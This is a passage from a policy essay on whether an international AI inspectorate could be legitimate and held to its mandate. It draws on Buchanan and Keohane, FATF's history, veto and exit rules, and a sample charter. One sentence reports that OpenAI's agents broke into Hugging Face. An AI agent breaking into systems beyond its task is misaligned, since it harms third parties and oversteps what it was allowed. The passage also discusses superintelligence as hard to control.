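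Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, objected that international bodies can harm democracy because they are highly political. If so, moving a decision to such a body may only move the lobbying there. In a response also called *Multilateralism and Democracy*, Keohane and his co-authors said their critics had confused participation with representation, since limiting direct participation can make a system represent more people. The distinction is fair, but it does not settle whom an AI body would represent. Most of the people who understand its work would work, or hope to work, for the companies it examined.

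### A test of legitimacy that does not require elections

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane agree with Dahl that worldwide democracy is out of reach, but they argue that global institutions can be legitimate without it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule. Officials have this right if they are morally justified in making rules and seeking compliance, and if other people have reason to comply even with rules they would not have chosen. An institution can have this right without being perfectly just.

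Buchanan and Keohane think the consent of governments is not enough to make an international body legitimate, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic governments counts for more, but a weak country may join only because staying out would do it too much harm, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane therefore combine several tests. The last column of the table applies these tests to an AI inspectorate, which Buchanan and Keohane did not discuss.

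| Test | What it asks | Difficulty for an AI inspectorate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Do democracies that respect rights continue to support it? | The United States opposes new global structures for AI |
| Minimal morality | Does it avoid persistent violations of basic human rights? | It might accuse people on secret evidence |
| Comparative benefit | Does it provide something that people could not otherwise get? | Its value depends on catching cheats in time |
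| Integrity | Does it follow its own rules and pursue its stated goals? | Powerful members may demand exceptions |
| Openness | Can outsiders check its work and challenge whom it answers to? | Some of its findings would help attackers |

The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme is an example of a failure of integrity. In the 1990s it let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought humanitarian goods from 3,614. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the UN's overseers did not follow their own procedures.

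Openness matters most to Buchanan and Keohane because outsiders usually need information to judge whether an institution passes the other tests. They compare a secretive institution to a used-car dealer who won't let a buyer bring a mechanic, in which case the buyer should assume that something is wrong with the car. They also warn that an institution can be accountable to the wrong people, as with the World Bank, which has answered mainly to its largest donors.

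Buchanan and Keohane's standard of legitimacy offers weak protection against emergency powers because its tests are not strict requirements. They allow that an institution might fail one or two and still be legitimate if the alternative were bad enough and it had the will to improve. Leaders of international bodies who exceed their powers in an emergency justify themselves in much the same way. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could use this reasoning to excuse almost any failure.

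### Who decides if no shared body does

The test of comparative benefit requires comparing international bodies with a realistic alternative, and two decisions in 2026 show what that alternative looks like. In April the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) reports that in June, after Anthropic had released a scaled-back version called Fable 5, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models, which forced the company to disable both. Both decisions may have been sensible, but one company made the first and one government made the second, and people in other countries had no vote on either.

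| Who decides | Who can replace the decision-makers | Who is affected without a say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company | Its directors or shareholders | Users and everyone the product might harm |
| The US government | American voters | Everyone outside the United States |
| The US and China by agreement | American voters and the Chinese leadership | Everyone else |
| A treaty body | Member governments acting together | Citizens of outvoted or non-member states |

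The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council in September that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). A week later he wrote that voluntary self-regulation by companies was "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026).

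A libertarian would answer that a company has much less power over people than a government does. It can't tax or imprison anyone, its customers can leave, and rivals can offer something better. This is a good defence of a company's power over its customers, but it is weaker when the product harms people who never bought it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Higgs's ratchet theory fits national governments better than it fits an international secretariat, which makes national governments a harder case for the critics. If Yonk and Stamm are right that the American and Chinese governments each expand their powers in response to the other, an agreement that slowed the race might even restrain them by removing one reason to expand. But a treaty could also give both governments a new reason to monitor their own companies and researchers, since national officials would do most of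 the enforcing.

### What advocates asked for in 2026

*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors verified the destruction of its members' declared stockpiles. That organisation is a better precedent for inspection than for punishment. Syria used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013, and Russia's veto protected it from Security Council sanctions.

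The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* adds ozone depletion and climate change to the list of threats that rival states have tackled together. It cites two recent agreements, a UN convention against cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation, as evidence that states cooperate when they see a self-interest in it. The cybercrime convention also illustrates the critics' worry about collusion. Human rights groups campaigned against it because they feared that governments would use it to help one another monitor dissidents and journalists, which would also serve those governments' interests.

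Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the online magazine *Persuasion* for a treaty banning superintelligence. He calls superintelligence "the ultimate principal-agent problem", because people would depend on systems that were much more capable than they were and pursued goals of their own. Public-choice scholars use the same concept to explain why international officials are hard to control, but Miotti thinks superintelligent machines would be far harder to control.

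Miotti's proposal for an international ban on superintelligence needs less central authority than its aim suggests. The United States would ban superintelligence at home and then reach an agreement with other countries, each of which would police its own territory. If a country outside the agreement tried to build it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. Miotti thinks members could verify the ban because one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. But he concedes that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

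Miotti says no country has an interest in building a technology that could overpower every government. If governments agreed with him, they would be in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, and a treaty would be fairly easy to keep. But he also says that most policymakers do not take the danger seriously, so many of them are probably in a situation where a treaty would be harder to keep. Critics would add that officials would have to define superintelligence before anyone had seen it. They might draw the line cautiously and ban useful systems, and nobody would know which cures those systems would have helped discover.

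MIRI's draft treaty goes much further, providing for attacks on AI facilities even in countries that never joined. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories would not have to enforce the ban on those countries themselves, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. Military force would be used only after other methods, such as sanctions, had failed. Attacking a country for breaking a treaty it never signed is very hard to reconcile with any theory that bases authority on consent, though MIRI would presumably call it self-defence.

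In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked for strict controls without a new international body. He called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to make executives criminally liable for serious harm. He also wanted each country to halt work on AI that improves itself and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

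National regulation would let countries compare results and repeal rules that worked badly. But it would not end the race to develop AI, since a country that halted alone could fall behind its rivals. It could also restrict liberty more than a treaty would. A treaty that covered only the largest training runs would affect a few companies, while Aguirre's licences could apply to many more.

### Mistakes without a control group

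Libertarians answer all these proposals by extending Caplan's point about outside examples, arguing that governments learn from one another's errors only if they do different things. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a version of this idea called polycentric theory, although the paper is about giving an AI authority to govern, not about international agencies. According to this theory, many separate authorities preserve diversity, backups and room to experiment, all of which a single higher authority would reduce.

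Many governments imposed travel restrictions in 2020 against WHO's advice, which gives the argument some support. Benvenisti considers the advice imprudent, and because some governments ignored it, researchers could later compare the results. Had the advice been binding, every country would have had to follow it. Benvenisti, however, concludes from WHO's failures that it needs more power.

Whether it helps for countries to have different AI rules depends on how far the damage from a mistake spreads. Suppose ten countries each write their own rule, and each rule independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing badly. If the damage stays within the country that wrote the rule, separate rules are clearly better than a single global rule with the same chance of failure. On average one country suffers, and it can copy the other nine, whereas the global rule carries a 10 per cent chance that all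 ten suffer at once with no better example to copy.

Suppose that a failure in any country harms everyone, as an engineered virus might, and that each rule has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. If ten countries each set their own rule, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. With one global rule, it is 10 per cent. The global rule is therefore safer in this case. Separate rules would let countries compare results, but a failure may be so destructive that nobody survives to learn from them.

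The argument for international coordination is strong only for dangers that cross borders quickly and can't be undone. For those dangers, the libertarian argument for letting countries experiment is weak. But most problems with AI are probably not of this kind. If one country lets employers use an unreliable hiring program, its neighbours can watch what happens and decide differently. The argument for coordination therefore doesn't support an agency with authority over AI in general.

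### Facts and values

Much of this dispute is about facts. People disagree about whether the winner of an AI race would gain lasting dominance, whether inspectors could find a secret project in time, whether an accident in one country would spread to others, and whether the inspectorate would stay small. Evidence could narrow all of these disagreements. For example, trial inspections of willing companies would show how often inspectors miss a hidden training run.

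Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, so inspections and experiments can't settle them. Suppose two people both believe that an AI agency would cut the chance of a global catastrophe from 3 to 2 per cent and raise the chance of a lasting tyranny from 1 to 1.5 per cent. Because the reduction is twice the increase, each should support the agency if they consider such a tyranny less than twice as bad as the catastrophe, and oppose it if they consider it more than twice as bad.

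Some libertarians would reject the calculation because they think nobody may restrict peaceful people's freedom in order to improve the odds for others. But many libertarians also hold that nobody may expose others to serious danger without their consent. If an AI project could kill people across the world, its developers would be exposing others to such danger, and a government could stop them on libertarian grounds. The libertarian case against intervention then depends on how likely the danger is and how much risk a person may impose on strangers before violating their rights.

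## Whether legal limits can hold an international AI body to its mandate

Defenders of international coordination also answer critics that governments could design an AI body to avoid their objection. Governments could limit it to a list of powers, set a date for it to close, or let members leave or veto its decisions. They have tried all of these safeguards on other organisations, with uneven results.

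### Lists of powers and who interprets them

A narrow list of powers leaves all other powers to governments. This weakens the incentive premise, because officials who wanted a larger role would first need the body's members to change the treaty. It also weakens the AI premise, because a body that may only inspect large training runs cannot lawfully extend its work to chatbots or hiring software.

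Someone other than the body has to interpret the list. In 1993 WHO asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would break international law. In July 1996 the judges refused, by 11 votes to three, because WHO's work concerns the effects of such weapons on health and not their legality. The same day, they answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly, whose mandate is much broader. No court stopped the IMF's staff when they extended loan conditions from exchange rates to taxes and public administration.

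A list for AI would also go out of date. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that any threshold based on computing power would need adjusting as algorithms improve. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, offers a way to update limits without giving officials unlimited discretion. Its members can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The result binds every member. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

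### A veto that protects the cheat

Vetoes can prevent a frightened majority from expanding an international body's powers during a crisis, because a single veto holder can refuse. If an AI treaty had ten members and every penalty needed the consent of all ten, nine alarmed governments could not punish the tenth for a model that merely worried them. But the tenth government could also block a penalty if inspectors found 50,000 undeclared chips in its country.

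Taking away the accused country's vote helps only if it has no allies. In 1992, European governments suspended Yugoslavia from their security conference by "consensus minus one", a rule under which a single friendly government could have blocked the suspension.

The WTO has experienced both sides of the trade-off. Its rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects them, so the loser has no veto. But appointing its appeal judges requires consensus. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their mandate and blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals. After that, a country that lost a case could block the ruling by filing an appeal that could not be heard. The veto restrained the judges, whether or not they had overreached, but it also protected countries that broke the rules.

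An AI treaty could reduce the problem by requiring every member's consent to add a power, but only a majority vote that excludes the accused country to use an existing one. The outvoted country would still face a decision it opposed, so anyone who objects to all supranational authority would have to accept that some cheating would go unpunished.

### Leaving, suing and withholding money

A right to leave targets the comparison premise, since a country that can withdraw keeps its own alternative. It also gives small members some influence while they stay. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans report in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that exit clauses appear in 77 per cent of founding treaties that give some members more votes than others, 57 per cent of those that give each country one vote and decide by majority, and 41 per cent of those that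 require unanimity. Founders apparently treat exit as a substitute for a veto. The clauses have not made withdrawal more likely, but declining powers increasingly use exit and veto rights to "extort or sabotage" organisations they helped to create.

The right to leave a treaty is a poor safeguard when a state could use it to pursue the dangerous work the treaty forbids. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. An AI project could be much quicker. With the same notice period, a government could leave a treaty and finish a forbidden training run in little more than six months if the run took 100 days.

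Court review addresses the crisis and persistence premises because judges can strike down an emergency measure that a body's members want to keep. European judges in effect did this with the UN's blacklists. But international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed nearly 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity. An AI body's charter would therefore have to name a court and let companies and individuals bring claims there. Otherwise a developer that lost trade secrets through an inspector's carelessness might have nowhere to sue.

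Members can also control a body through its budget, which addresses the incentive premise. The UN's job cuts in 2026 showed how effective this can be. But the largest contributor also gains influence over matters unrelated to waste. An AI inspectorate that got a quarter of its money from Washington might hesitate to report an American company.

### Emergency rules written in advance

Governments can decide before a crisis who may declare an emergency, what the declaration allows and when it ends. Such rules address both the crisis and persistence premises. WHO has worked under such rules since 2007, and its emergency recommendations lapse after three months unless it renews them. It declared polio an emergency in May 2014 and was still renewing the declaration 11 years later. The renewals may have been reasonable, since polio had not disappeared, but they show that a short deadline achieves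 little when the same people can keep extending it.

Heath (2016), in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, argues that WHO's rules leave a deeper problem unsolved. WHO's authority rests on expert knowledge, but declaring an emergency is partly a political decision, so the decision can look unjustified on both expert and political grounds. Heath recommends "managed decentralization, epistemic openness, and forced dissent". For an AI body, this might mean letting national institutes choose their own responses, publishing the evidence and any doubts about it, and appointing someone to argue that there is no emergency.

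### The task force that became permanent

Expiry dates are the most direct answer to the premise that international bodies persist, because supporters have to justify a body again after the original fear may have faded. The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community had a 50-year term and lapsed on schedule in 2002, although the European Community inherited its work and assets.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, could have closed at several points. The G7, a group of rich democracies, created it because of alarm about the drug trade, at a Paris summit whose conclusions, the *Economic Declaration*, are dated 16 July 1989. It had 16 members, 15 countries and the European Commission, and was due to make recommendations by the following April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Summit Stresses Ecological Threat*. It met the deadline,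 and the British finance minister, John Major, announced the report's publication on 19 April, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament.

The task force had now done what the G7 asked, but its members kept it going. In 1991 it began checking whether members followed its 40 recommendations. According to its annual report for 1993–94, FATF decided to continue for five more years and to cover the proceeds of other serious crimes as well as drug money. In April 1998 ministers endorsed a further plan for 1999 to 2004, according to FATF's report for that year.

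After the attacks of September 2001, FATF took on terrorist financing, which its next mandate described as "an entirely new area of work". BFSB's *FATF Under Review* (2004) reported that, shortly before ministers met to consider that mandate, the secretariat said the group would "only continue to exist if its member governments agree that it is necessary". On 14 May 2004 the ministers extended FATF's mandate for eight years, to December 2012. FATF counted this as its third extension, and the earlier ones had lasted five years.

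On 20 April 2012 ministers renewed FATF's mandate again, until 2020, and FATF added the financing of weapons of mass destruction to its work that year. Ministers praised the flexibility of its task-force structure and wanted to keep it, according to FATF's *Declaration of the Ministers and Representatives of the Financial Action Task Force* (2012). They removed the end date on 12 April 2019 by approving FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), which describes the group as having "evolved from a temporary forum to a sustained public and political commitment". Ministers now review its progress every two years, but FATF no longer needs them to renew its mandate to continue.

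Expiry dates therefore gave ministers five occasions to end the task force, and they extended it every time. That supports the persistence premise more than the incentive premise. The secretariat grew from three full-time staff to 50 over three decades, according to FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). But the group decides by consensus and depends on members' contributions, so its officials could hardly have kept it going against members' wishes. Members also still had a reason to extend it, because money laundering had not ended.

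The recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) are not legally binding, and its mandate states that it creates no legal obligations. The FATF's power comes from publishing lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, which it has done since 2000. Banks become wary of customers in a listed country, so trade there costs more or stops. By February 2019 the FATF had named 69 countries, and 44 of them had made enough changes to come off the list. After it examined laws on terrorist financing in nearly 200 jurisdictions in 2015, 96 countries passed new laws. It had less success in changing practice. None of the countries it had assessed by 2019 was highly effective at stopping people from hiding money behind companies.

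A critic would worry about who took these decisions. The FATF had 38 members in 2019, but its standards reached 205 jurisdictions, most of which took part only through regional groups. A country that changed its law to get off the list usually had no vote on whether the FATF should continue. It also had no treaty to leave, and it could not challenge a binding order in court because the FATF had never issued one. In March 2019 the UN Security Council gave binding force to the FATF principle that states must criminalise every type of terrorist financing.

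The FATF's survival was not unusual. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) covers 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014, of which 61 died, merged into another body or were replaced by a successor. Exit clauses, loosely worded mandates, majority voting, and clauses on expiry or amendment had no clear effect on survival. Organisations with more than 50 staff were less likely to die. Limiting a body's staff might therefore do more to prevent it from becoming permanent than setting a closing date, although powerful states may give more staff to the organisations they intend to keep. The study also counted expiry and amendment clauses together, so it offers little evidence about expiry dates alone.

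A stricter expiry clause could require national parliaments to ratify the treaty again, which is much harder than getting ministers to agree at a meeting. But it would end limits just as easily when they were still useful. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

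The FATF is also a model for a plan to govern AI without a central regulator. Trager, Anka Reuel (Marcus's co-author on the earlier call for an agency) and others propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. It would set minimum safety standards with those regulators. Each country would write the standards into its own law, for instance by requiring licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would then check whether the country had the laws and could enforce them.

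Certified countries would put pressure on uncertified ones by refusing products that relied on their AI, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this, since the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls short of international standards. Trager and colleagues suggest going further by making these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a government that did not impose them would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, but they warn that if one large market left the system, others might follow.

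The plan answers some public-choice objections well. National officials would do the inspecting, which keeps the international staff small and makes it harder for foreign governments to learn a developer's secrets. International staff would monitor companies only in countries that asked for it, although some versions of the plan would make this a condition of trade.

Refusal could still be very expensive. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of AI products a year, 80 per cent of it to certified countries, and meeting the standards would cost its companies $500 million. Refusing certification would put $8 billion of annual sales at risk. Its parliament would be legally free to refuse but would almost certainly comply, as many parliaments did when the FATF listed their countries.

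Established producers might also write standards that their own companies already met. Two of the plan's 12 authors worked for Microsoft, though the plan does not represent their employers' views. Trager and colleagues want the board to include technical experts, civil society and countries without advanced AI industries, partly to stop members from using the organisation for other political purposes. They are open to setting it up without a treaty, perhaps as a private non-profit body. That would be faster, but parliaments would lose the chance to ratify or reject its charter.

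### Many small authorities

Polycentric governance spreads the work further, among standards committees, small groups of states and informal norms that no single body controls. It has strong support within public choice itself. Elinor Ostrom, a former president of the Public Choice Society, shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for work showing that local people often manage forests, pastures and fisheries well without a central authority. In the places that succeeded, users could usually see what their neighbours were doing. AI developers keep their training runs secret, so they would find it harder to monitor one another.

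*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) compares having one central body with having many separate ones. A central body would have more political weight and avoid duplicated work, but it might be slow and brittle, and a badly designed one could be worse than none. With many bodies, a mistake by one does less harm, but governments and companies can seek out the one with the least demanding rules.

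Dispersing authority does not remove self-interest, because companies supply many of the experts who write technical standards. People often have to pay to read those standards. In 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that the public was entitled to free access to toy-safety standards that formed part of EU law. A voter who wanted to object to an AI standard might first have to find out which committee wrote it. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, limits industry's influence by giving environmental, social and economic members equal voting power, and an AI standards body could do the same.

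Small groups of states can also become powerful, as the FATF did after starting with 16 members. Networks can be powerful too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could halt the development of a model whose risks were unacceptable. It would make little difference to a company whether such an order came from a network or a single agency. Libertarians therefore have less reason to favour dispersed bodies when import rules or government contracts make their standards compulsory than when companies can ignore them.

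### One inspectorate with every safeguard

Suppose governments create an inspectorate for training runs above 10^26 operations and write all these limits into its charter.

| Clause in the charter | Premise it targets | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors may visit registered sites, count chips, check records and publish findings, and do nothing else | Incentive | Governments treat the findings as orders |
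| A double majority may lower the threshold, by at most half each year | AI | Training methods improve faster |
| The staff may include no more than 150 inspectors, and members pay for them | Incentive | The largest payer uses its money to win favours |
| Emergency inspections last 30 days, and members may renew them twice | Crisis | The danger outlasts the 90 days |
| A member may leave after a year's notice | Comparison | A country leaves in order to build what the treaty forbids |
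| A court may annul the inspectorate's acts | Crisis and persistence | Judges defer to experts or cannot see secret evidence |
| The treaty ends after ten years unless parliaments ratify it again | Persistence | It lapses while people still need it |

The limit on staff would be workable at first. If 300 sites each needed four week-long visits a year from a team of four, the visits would take 4,800 weeks of staff time, or 120 inspectors working 40 weeks each. If a lower threshold raised the number of sites to 3,000, the inspectorate would need 1,200 inspectors, and the body's members would have to decide openly whether to pay for them.

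The limit on lowering the threshold would have a more serious drawback. If the computing needed to train a dangerous model fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop by a factor of 243 in five years, while the threshold could drop by a factor of only 32. A developer could then train the model with about an eighth of the computing that triggers inspections. A charter that let officials lower the threshold as fast as the computing requirement fell would give them the discretion that critics fear.

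These clauses would make it hard for the inspectorate's staff to expand its powers. They would do little to help voters understand its work, and would not restrain national police who cited the treaty as a reason to monitor domestic researchers. A country could also attach trade penalties to the inspectorate's findings without amending its charter.

The great powers could override the AI body's charter. Under the UN Charter, members' obligations to the UN prevail over their other treaties, so the Security Council could order a country to admit AI inspectors even if the body's own rules gave them no right of entry. It did much the same in 1991, when it ordered Iraq to admit nuclear inspectors. Each permanent member could veto such an order against itself, but most other countries would have to rely on one of those five to veto it for them.
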